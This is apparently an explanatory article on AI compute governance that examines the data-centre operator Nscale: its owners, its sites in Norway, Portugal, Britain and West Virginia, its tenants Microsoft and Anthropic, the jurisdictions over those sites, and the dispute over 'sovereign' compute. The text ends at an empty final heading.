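# Nscale's European data centres and the governance of AI compute

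## What compute governance is, and where Nscale fits

Compute governance means using control over computing power ("compute"), or information about it, to steer or oversee the development of artificial intelligence. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres, which companies use to train and run AI models. Governments already practise compute governance when they restrict chip exports, subsidise national computing centres or require developers to report very large training runs.

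Nscale is a London company, founded in 2024, that builds data centres and rents out large clusters of Nvidia chips. It became widely known in 2025 through two projects with OpenAI, Stargate Norway and Stargate UK. Its main customers are now Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Companies like Nscale stand between the chip makers and the AI developers. Governing AI through compute requires deciding who can use these companies' capacity, which governments have authority over it, and what the companies must check or report.

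### The case for overseeing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues at length for governing AI through compute, which is one of the three technical inputs to an AI model, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and can't be recalled once they are public. Chips are physical objects, so regulators can control them in ways that don't work for files.

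Large clusters are easy to detect. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each eight-chip machine draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A site of that size needs permits and a large grid connection, and it is usually visible in satellite images. But a regulator needs the operator's records to find out what the chips are computing.

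Compute is also excludable, because whoever physically holds a chip can cut its network connection. Developers must own chips or, more commonly, rent them, and a provider cannot give the same capacity to two customers at the same time.

Inspectors can also measure compute. By counting a cluster's chips and looking up their speed, they can work out what it is able to train. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ of them a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run uses 20,000 H100s at 40% of that speed, it performs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second and passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about two weeks.

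The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Its dominance looks a little less complete now. *AI chips*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts shipments of Google's rival chips in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter.

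Sastry and colleagues see three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. They can make AI development more visible, for example through a registry of chips or compulsory reports on large training runs. They can change who gets to build what, as when a state buys capacity for its universities. They can also use compute to help enforce rules, because a provider can refuse or disconnect a customer who breaks them. Enforcement depends heavily on cloud companies, since most AI development happens on rented chips. This is why there is interest in know-your-customer checks, a duty borrowed from banking to establish who a client is.

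The same paper also lists the dangers of compute governance. Monitoring can invade privacy, a regulator's records of training runs would attract spies, and control over compute can concentrate power in whoever holds it. The paper proposes exempting small-scale computing entirely. It also acknowledges that some narrow models could be dangerous despite using very little compute, and that checks on large clusters would miss them.

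### Training a model and running one

Most of the criticism since 2024 concerns the difference between training and use. In training, thousands of closely connected chips process a huge body of data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's parameters as they go. Use, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time somebody sends it a request. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. A popular service runs many copies at once, so it too needs thousands of chips in specialised buildings.

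Inference already uses more compute than training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference and predicts that inference's share will grow. Part of the reason is that developers now get better answers by using more compute when a model runs, letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times.

This is a problem for rules that count only training FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways around such thresholds. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, achieves comparable ability with even less compute, and fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted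 and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* (2026) draws the milder conclusion that training thresholds still work as a first filter but need a second set of rules for models in operation.

These objections weaken the case for thresholds more than the case for watching large clusters. A distilled model on a few dozen chips will escape notice, but a service with millions of users or a company running thousands of AI agents still needs a lot of computing capacity. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that heavy inference may push users towards cloud providers, where know-your-customer rules could apply to them. None of these works is about Nscale, but the argument implies that a rule covering only training runs would miss any customer who rents a whole Nscale site for inference.

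### Who holds the world's AI compute

In the newest figures by country, published in *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An earlier dataset, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75% and 15%, but it covered AI supercomputers rather than chip imports. The drop in China's share may therefore reflect the change in method as much as a real decline.

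Customs records rely on declarations, which can be inaccurate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total.

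Ownership is more concentrated in AI compute than in most markets. Epoch AI estimates that five very large technology companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *AI Chip Owners* describes how Epoch AI makes these estimates. Researchers take chip sales from the makers' accounts, divide them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, convert the totals to H100-equivalents, and run simulations to get a range. The estimates exclude smuggled chips and don't show where chips are located. They also include chips that are not yet in use, because weeks or months can pass between a delivery and a working cluster.

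For Nscale, the important gap is that the dataset tracks ownership and counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the compute they use. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and then rents it to its own customers. A chip that Nscale owns and Microsoft uses therefore counts as Nscale's, so the 71% probably understates how much capacity the hyperscalers control.

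Europe's share of AI compute is small and poorly measured. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts it at roughly 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. The forecast uses a database of known and announced AI sites of 10 megawatts or more, which it expects to reach about 2 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026. It acknowledges that announced sites may never open and that the database may omit others. The forecast's own figures suggest the share may be lower than 5%. It puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold annually, which would make Europe's 2 gigawatts nearer 3% by the end of the year. The count also includes Norway and the United Kingdom, where Nscale has most of its European sites, so the EU's share is lower still.

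In September 2026 a group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed an ambitious target for Europe of 15% of world AI capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). On 30 November the same figure appeared in a blueprint by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) attributes the plan to the European Commission. *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (The News International, 2026) describes it as non-binding.

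Europe 2031 projects that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031. Fifteen per cent of that is about 55 gigawatts, but the sites now built or announced in Europe would total 21. The EU's main public project is a set of large computing centres called AI "gigafactories", for which the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 as part of its InvestAI initiative. For scale, Nscale's agreements with Anthropic alone are worth up to $44.6 billion, though a rental contract is not directly comparable to a public fund. If Europe gets anywhere near 15 per cent, private companies will have built most of the capacity, largely for American tenants.

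### How a neocloud works

Nscale is a neocloud, one of the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often in bulk to a few large customers, though it calls itself "the hyperscaler engineered for AI" (Nscale, 2025).

It begins with land and power. A site is worth little without a grid connection of tens or hundreds of megawatts, and whoever owns a connected site can trade it for a share of the business. Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, did so in September 2025, when it put $285 million in cash and land into Nscale for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

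The neocloud then needs an anchor customer, a large tenant whose commitment makes it possible to finance the building. OpenAI was to be that tenant at Narvik in northern Norway, a site that Microsoft now rents. A start-up has little credit of its own, but a bank can lend against a signed contract for years of rent from Microsoft, and the chips can serve as further security.

The company then orders the chips and builds the halls. A conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, but the prefabricated modules Nscale gained by acquiring the firm Kontena in 2024 can arrive within months. A neocloud collects rent only once the cluster works, so it spends heavily long before it earns. Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026).

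Two features of this model matter for governance. First, the anchor customer has great influence over what gets built, because Nscale cannot get a loan without its signed contract. Second, the company that can shut off the chips may not deal directly with the person using them. When Nscale rents a hall to Microsoft and Microsoft rents capacity to a third firm, Nscale's customer checks may cover only Microsoft.

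Other European providers are set up differently. Nebius, an Amsterdam company that emerged from the break-up of the Russian internet group Yandex, was already listed in New York when it agreed in September 2025 to supply Microsoft with compute from a site in New Jersey. In November 2025 Anthropic chose Fluidstack, which began in Britain, to build data centres in Texas and New York. Mistral, the French AI developer, announced its own compute business in June 2025, to serve outside customers as well as its own models. For its own models, Mistral is both developer and operator, so there is no separate operator to check on the developer. Nscale most resembles Fluidstack because it is a young company with a British base whose largest commitments come from American firms.

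### Nscale's origin, owners and delayed listing

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, an Australian provider of cryptocurrency mining infrastructure that Nscale's founder, Josh Payne, co-founded. Cryptocurrency mining and AI data centres both need a lot of cheap electricity and buildings that can shed heat. In May 2026, a reorganisation placed Arkon and the rest of the group under a single English parent company, Nscale Limited.

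Aker led Nscale's $1.1 billion round in September 2025 and, with the American investor 8090 Industries, a further $2 billion round in 2026 that valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, joined the board. Nvidia invested in both rounds, and under the listing plan it alone will hold a class of non-voting shares. That limits its formal say, but Nscale has to listen to Nvidia anyway because Nvidia designs all the chips it rents out.

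Nscale has described itself as Britain's "only full-stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider", and government press releases have called it a "British firm". "Sovereign" can refer to where chips are, who owns or operates them, or whose law applies, and at Nscale these involve different countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that a government can gain some legal hold over capacity abroad through operators headquartered on its soil. By that reasoning, Britain would have some claim on Nscale's data halls in Norway or Texas. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, are more cautious. They say that a firm's headquarters and the territory where it operates each give a state some connection to the activity, but that neither alone establishes control.

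On 18 September 2026 Nscale filed to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* cites reports that the company hoped for a valuation of $35 billion. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called it a "puny" entrant with a large backlog of contracts. Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026), published on the Chinese financial site on 4 December, reports that Nscale has postponed the listing until 2027, probably March, because investors' confidence has wavered and its British and Norwegian projects have run into obstacles. The company still needs at least $30 billion in debt and equity to build what it has promised Anthropic, and Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026) adds that the contract could end if the financing falls short or the schedule slips.

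## The Norwegian and Portuguese sites rented by Microsoft

Nscale's best-known Norwegian site is at Kvandal, just outside Narvik and inside the Arctic Circle. Hydropower is abundant there and local demand is low. The power lines can carry only part of the surplus elsewhere, so electricity costs much less than the European average.

### How Microsoft took OpenAI's place at Narvik

On 31 July 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and Aker announced Stargate Norway. Nscale planned 230 megawatts of capacity, hoped to add another 290, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 (Nscale 2025). Nscale and Aker were to own the site equally through a joint venture. The two companies had committed about $1 billion for a first phase of only 20 megawatts, and the site would grow "as customer contracts are secured".

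OpenAI had not signed such a contract. It wrote in *Introducing Stargate Norway* that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning an early buyer of capacity, with the option to take more later.

Nscale also said that it and Aker would offer Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to the chips. OpenAI's wording was weaker, saying that the two companies would "work to provide" it. Any surplus would go to public and private users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. Neither announcement gave a number of chips, a price or a rule for deciding who qualified.

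In September 2025 Microsoft signed a five-year contract worth $6.2 billion for part of the Narvik site, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI still expected to be a tenant as well at that point. In April 2026 Nscale announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional chips, from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation, in 2027. OpenAI had been in talks for capacity at Narvik but had not signed an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

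OpenAI did not describe this as a withdrawal. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would work with Microsoft to get compute there, as it does in other countries. OpenAI may therefore still use Narvik, as Microsoft's customer rather than Nscale's.

### What is running, and who owns it

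Narvik is still under construction. In September, Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, less than half of the 230 announced, and planned to finish them in 2027. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, also gave 2027 for the first data centre at Narvik. Fenstad still named OpenAI as the customer, but the April reports are more specific and include OpenAI's own account.

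Nscale's November prospectus listed 50,000 active chips at seven sites, up from 25,000 at five sites at the end of August, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), but the coverage does not identify the two new sites. Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reports that Nscale also switched on its first Vera Rubin servers that month but did not say where. Some of these machines may be at Narvik, but the target of 100,000 chips there by the end of 2026 is out of reach, since Nscale has only half that number running across all its sites. The Norwegian site known to be operating is a smaller one at Glomfjord, which has a capacity of 30 megawatts, according to Computer Weekly.

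Nscale now owns the Narvik site outright. In March 2026, it and Aker merged their joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. A lobbying registration filed in July with the Clerk of the US House of Representatives (2026) lists the stake of Aker's data-centre holding company as 22.68%. The Norwegian regional energy group Nordkraft has formed a company with Nscale to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export credit agency, is one of five lenders behind a $790 million loan that Nscale announced in May 2026. The lenders may provide another $790 million for a further 115 megawatts, but have not committed to it.

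Nobody appears to have formally withdrawn the promise of priority access, but there is little sign that it still applies. Nscale's April 2026 announcement does not mention it, and quotes Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive, on giving "Microsoft customers" the infrastructure they need. By then, Nscale had also changed its standard description of its infrastructure from "sovereign-grade", used in July 2025, to "enterprise-grade".

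There may be little spare computing capacity to share. The original plan was for 100,000 chips and 230 megawatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Microsoft's 30,000 new chips would need about 69 of the 100 megawatts under construction, not counting its earlier $6.2 billion order. Norwegian start-ups, like any other customer, will be able to rent from Microsoft's cloud, and Nscale could still reserve chips for them in a later building.

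### Sines, the site inside the EU

At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, Nscale rents space from Start Campus, a Portuguese data-centre developer, and supplies the chips to Microsoft. In October 2025 Start Campus announced that Nscale would install 12,600 Blackwell Ultra chips, which Nvidia sells in racks called the GB300 NVL72. *Microsoft to Rent Nscale AI Data Center Capacity in Portugal* (Horta e Costa, 2025) gave early 2026 as the expected start.

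Sines is much further along than Narvik. In May 2026 Nscale described the 12,600 chips there as deployed, and *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Portugal among the countries where Nscale had running sites in September. If the 25,000 chips Nscale then had in operation include those in Sines, the site held about half of the total. Microsoft has since ordered more than 66,000 Rubin chips for Sines, with deliveries from late 2027. Nscale is to invest €465 million in a second building of 200 megawatts and another €230 million in shared infrastructure.

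Microsoft was the intended tenant at Sines from the start. No developer dropped out, and there was no announced promise to local researchers.

### Who has authority over Narvik

Several governments have some authority over the chips at both sites, each through a different part of the business.

| | Narvik | Sines |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid | Norway, with EU market law through the EEA | Portugal, with EU law directly |
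| Building | Nscale | Start Campus |
| Operator of the chips | Nscale (British) | Nscale (British) |
| Tenant | Microsoft (American) | Microsoft (American) |
| Chips | Nvidia, under US export rules | Nvidia, under US export rules |
| Models | Chosen by Microsoft and its customers | Chosen by Microsoft and its customers |

Norway has the most direct power, because the machines are on its territory. Nscale can't build without land, water and a grid connection. Its plan for a site of up to one gigawatt at Hemnes, further south, depends on other applicants leaving a queue for electricity that Valle describes as already full. Local politicians in Narvik have allowed planning for a seawater cooling plant to go ahead, but they want Nscale to document how the warmer water affects marine life. They also require the company to replace a wooded play area if construction damages it, as reported in Digi.no's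 *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*.

Beyond its powers over the building, the Norwegian government can use the Security Act to stop activity that threatens national security. In 2021 it used the act to block the sale of Bergen Engines, an engine maker, to a Russian-controlled company. Whether ministers could use the act to halt a particular training run in a rented data hall is untested. Norway also now requires data-centre operators to register with the state.

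Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to it. An EU law takes effect there once the EEA's members add it to their agreement and Norway adopts it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, went through this process in 2018. Laws like the GDPR apply in Portugal without this process.

Britain's authority comes through Nscale's English parent, which, according to Rijo, will become a public company, Nscale plc, before the New York listing. English courts can order the parent to produce documents, and British sanctions bind British companies wherever they do business. The British government could therefore forbid Nscale to serve a sanctioned customer at Narvik. But a subsidiary incorporated in Norway is a Norwegian company, and British sanctions would bind it only through instructions from its parent.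 Nobody has tested what happens if a British order to Nscale conflicts with Norwegian law.

Microsoft, the tenant, is subject to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. Congress passed the act after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, but said this had never happened.

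The GDPR, by contrast, restricts companies from handing over personal data on a foreign court's order unless an international agreement or another legal ground allows it. European courts have yet to settle which obligation prevails when a cloud company faces both. It's also unclear how far the CLOUD Act applies to Nscale itself. The company has American campuses and so is probably within American jurisdiction, but an operator that rents out bare machines may have no access to its tenants' encrypted data.

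The CLOUD Act gives investigators access to data, but it does not allow the US government to take over chips or cut off a customer, whereas sanctions can. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

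The American government also has influence over the models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the online journal Lawfare, describes the episode, which is the clearest recent example of how little a data centre's location can matter. An order to the developer could be enough to stop a model from running at Narvik, without the cooperation of Norway, Nscale or Microsoft. Microsoft could still run another model on the chips, but a Norwegian hospital or company that had built its work around the withdrawn one would have no remedy in Norway. No government has yet aimed such an order at a particular European site.

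### American rules for the chips

American export rules still apply to a chip after it is sold. If Nscale wanted to move Nvidia chips from Narvik to China, it would need an American licence, even though the seller would be British and the shipment would leave from Norway. The United States could also restrict future deliveries to a company that broke the rules, which is a serious threat to a business that rents out only Nvidia hardware. It's much less clear what the United States could do about chips already installed in an allied country, beyond withholding spare parts and support.

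For a few months in 2025, the American government planned to limit most countries' imports of advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published that January, sorted countries into three groups. Norway and Britain were among 18 places that could import the chips with few limits. Portugal was in the middle group with most other countries, and China and other states under American arms embargoes were in the bottom group. The rule also divided the EU, placing only ten of its 27 members in the top group. The European Commission objected the day the rule was published.

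A middle-group country could generally import about 50,000 H100-class chips in total between 2025 and 2027. Microsoft's 66,000 Rubin chips for Sines would have exceeded that cap by themselves, and each is several times as powerful as an H100. However, a company with its headquarters in the United States or a favoured country could apply for a general authorisation to bypass the cap and place up to 7% of its AI compute in any single middle-group country. Nscale could have applied because it is British, but a Portuguese competitor with the same building and customer could not. Under this rule, the operator's nationality would therefore have mattered a great deal at Sines and hardly at all at Narvik.

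The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A company would have needed permission to send the controlled weights to many foreign data centres.

None of this took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It published guidance on how to spot chips on their way to China, and warned cloud companies, including foreign ones, that they may need a licence if they know a customer will train models for Chinese military or weapons programmes. It did not introduce another worldwide system at the time, and the Trump administration then negotiated with individual governments, beginning with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

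The older licensing rules of 2022 and 2023 remained in force. Under them, companies can generally ship advanced chips to Norway, Britain and Portugal without a licence, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in China or another restricted country. Nscale's European sites therefore have good access to chips as long as American policy stays the same, but the Diffusion Rule showed that the US government can change the terms for a whole country at short notice.

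### The dispute over "sovereign compute"

Both partners in Stargate Norway, Nscale and OpenAI, used the word "sovereign". Nscale promised infrastructure "for sovereign AI workloads across Europe, fully aligned with European regulatory frameworks", and its chief executive, Josh Payne, called sovereign infrastructure essential to staying competitive. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help deliver "Norway's sovereign AI goals". Peck's *Start Campus, Nscale to deploy NVIDIA Blackwell in the EU* used similar language about Sines, presenting it as a milestone for "sovereign AI capacity within the EU".

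The companies base their case on location. European privacy law applies to a data centre in Europe, data need not leave the region, and local authorities can inspect the premises. OpenAI makes the same argument for OpenAI for Countries, the programme that included Stargate Norway, saying that data centres inside a country help protect the sovereignty of its data. These are real advantages. For example, a Norwegian hospital that may not send patient records abroad can use a data hall in Norway but not one in Texas.

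*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, offers a stricter test. The researchers ask separately whether a country has AI compute on its territory, whether a domestic company provides it, and whether the chips come from a domestic vendor. They checked the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and recorded where each offered AI chips at the end of 2024. They found 132 locations in just over thirty countries. American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Most of the chips were Nvidia's.

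On these figures, Europe does reasonably well on territory but badly on everything else. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reached a similar result with a different method. It found that American companies operated 48% of the capacity it reviewed outside the United States, weighted by investment. Both studies have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues counted locations, so a small cluster counts as much as a huge one, and their nine companies did not include neoclouds such as Nscale. The 48% figure is based on public investment announcements, some of which will never become working data centres.

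At Narvik, Norway clearly passes the test on territory and fails it on chips. The provider is harder to classify. Nscale operates the machines, so Narvik might count as European, though not as Norwegian. But Hawkins and colleagues studied the companies that sell cloud services to the public, and customers will deal with Microsoft, so Narvik would count as American by their method. The results are the same for Sines, although a Portuguese landlord is also involved there.

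None of the three levels covers who gets to use the chips. A country could own the land, the cloud company and the chip factory and still have every machine rented to somebody else. The priority-access promise probably mattered more to Norwegian researchers than the "sovereign" label, but no published contract includes it. Norway could have asked for such a contract when Nscale needed a grid connection, and again when it later wanted a loan from Eksfin. The state could have made a fixed number of chip-hours for Norwegian users a condition of the loan, and it could still do so if Nscale asks for the money for the next 115 megawatts.

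## Stalled British sites and the larger campus in West Virginia

At Narvik, Microsoft leased the capacity that OpenAI had left. Nscale's two large British projects also lost their customers in 2026, but no other tenant replaced them. Nscale had announced both projects on 16 September 2025, at the start of President Trump's state visit to Britain. One, Stargate UK, was a plan to run OpenAI's models in Britain. The other was a planned data centre for Microsoft at Loughton, in Essex.

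### Stargate UK

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) described a partnership with Nscale and Nvidia for work where legal jurisdiction matters, such as public services, finance and national security. Nscale would install the chips at several sites, including Cobalt Park near Newcastle. OpenAI promised only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time.

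The UK government was firmer. In a press release the same day, *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, it said OpenAI would "take" the first 8,000. The release also promised more than 5,000 jobs and up to £30 billion of private investment, but these figures were for a whole AI Growth Zone, an area where the government tries to speed up planning and power connections for data centres. The investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion of the total to a separate site at Blyth, and the other £20 billion was money that future partners might bring.

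OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It told reporters it would go ahead once regulation and the cost of energy made long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) says the regulatory problem is copyright and adds that OpenAI gave no timeline for resuming.

Neither reason fully explains the pause. Britain's copyright dispute is mainly about training models on other people's work, whereas OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run finished models. Electricity is expensive in Britain, but chips cost far more. At the roughly 2.2 kilowatts per chip that Nscale planned for Loughton, 8,000 chips would draw about 17 megawatts. If British power cost £100 more per megawatt-hour than power elsewhere, the chips would cost about £15 million a year more to run, compared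 with a purchase price of probably several hundred million pounds. That extra cost is significant but hardly enough to stop the project by itself. Bloomberg also links the pause to OpenAI's efforts to limit spending before a stock-market listing.

The British technology department played the news down. *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on hold* (Mobile World Live, 2026) reports the department as saying that the project was still a key part of a wider push for computing capacity, and that it would keep working with OpenAI. OpenAI said it would still honour its commitments to bring AI into British public services. It can do that from data centres abroad, but the offer would then no longer be "sovereign". Stargate UK still appears to be on hold.

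### Loughton

Microsoft's commitment to Loughton was more definite. Nscale (2025) announced a site of 50 megawatts, expandable to 90, with 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to support Microsoft's Azure cloud services across Britain. Nscale pledged £2 billion to build it and expected 250 permanent jobs. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, presented it as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre (Williams, 2026, *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project*), although the British-owned chips would have served an American company's cloud.

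The opening of the data centre, on the site of an old scaffolding warehouse, slipped to early 2027 because Nscale wanted newer Nvidia chips, as Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears* reports. The local council also wanted proof that the data centre would not raise residents' electricity bills.

Nscale had planning permission and expected a 90-megawatt grid connection, but news emerged in July 2026 that the connection would not be ready for the 2027 opening. Pratty (2026), in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*, reports that Nscale was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of fuel cells. The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* adds that the plan was to generate electricity from natural gas.

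In October the Telegraph reported that Nscale could not expect a grid connection until the 2030s and that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Dina (2026) notes in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* that the Telegraph gave no reason for Microsoft's decision. The delay is a likely reason, because chips ordered for 2027 would be several generations old by the time the grid could power them.

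Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it remained committed to Loughton, where it was exploring other sources of power, and to finding more British sites. After Microsoft left, Loughton had planning permission but no anchor customer or grid connection this decade.

The energy regulator, Ofgem, is trying to shorten the queue for grid connections. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that contracted demand rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80 of them. Britain's peak demand is under 50 gigawatts, so many of these projects will never be built. Ofgem has proposed that large data centres pay a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. They would get the money back when the site received power and lose it if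 they left the queue early.

For a 90-megawatt site like Loughton, the fee would be between £21 million and £64 million. A serious developer could probably afford that, but a speculator holding queue places for several hypothetical sites might not. If the bottleneck is the physical network around London, though, removing speculative projects from the queue may not bring Loughton's connection forward by much.

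### Monarch and its own power plant

Nscale's largest project is the Monarch campus in Mason County, West Virginia. In March 2026, Nscale agreed to buy the company that owned the 2,250-acre site. Nscale (2026) also announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity, 27 times the first stage of Loughton. A letter of intent usually does not commit either company to the main deal. Microsoft withdrew during the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*.

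Anthropic took Microsoft's place in August with a six-year contract for about 460 megawatts, roughly a third of what Microsoft had considered. Nscale's shareholder Aker first announced the contract in a stock-market notice that did not name the customer. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* cited Reuters for the name. Nscale then named Anthropic in its prospectus and valued the agreements at up to $44.6 billion, or about $7.4 billion a year if spread evenly over six years.

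Monarch is meant to avoid the problem that stopped Loughton. Nscale plans to generate electricity on the campus with gas-fired equipment from Caterpillar, on a "microgrid", a local network that can run separately from the public one. Nscale therefore doesn't have to wait for a utility to build new lines, but it needs a gas supply, generators and air-pollution permits, and it has to run a power station. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, the first 2 gigawatts are due in the first half of 2028, and the campus could expand to more than 8 gigawatts by 2031.

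Two gigawatts of on-site gas engines running all year would emit about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Generating power on site also changes who can influence the project. At Narvik and Loughton, the grid operator could delay Nscale if it had no capacity to offer, and a government could attach conditions to a connection. They would have little of that influence at Monarch. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that lets the state certify microgrid districts for data centres and limits the power of counties and towns to restrict them. Federal and state authorities would still have their powers over emissions, chips and the companies involved.

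Monarch is also largely unbuilt, and Nscale has not secured the money to build it. Rijo reports that no lender or investor had committed financing for the Anthropic project when the company filed its prospectus in September. Nscale still needs at least $30 billion, about ten times what it hoped to raise from its postponed listing. Planning documents cited by The Next Web put the cost of the full campus and power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. The contract with Anthropic helps Nscale borrow, but it doesn't guarantee that the campus will be built, because Anthropic can end it.

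Nscale has had more success with smaller American sites. In August it closed loans of up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for one in Madison, North Carolina, about $3 billion in total, according to Nscale (2026). Both loans have investment-grade ratings, and Nscale can draw the money in stages as it installs equipment. Nscale also agreed to build a site of up to 240 megawatts in Texas for Microsoft, with about 104,000 GB300 chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). Lenders will evidently provide Nscale with a few billion dollars, but Monarch would require ten times as much, for a site that also needs its own power station.

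### What the order book counts

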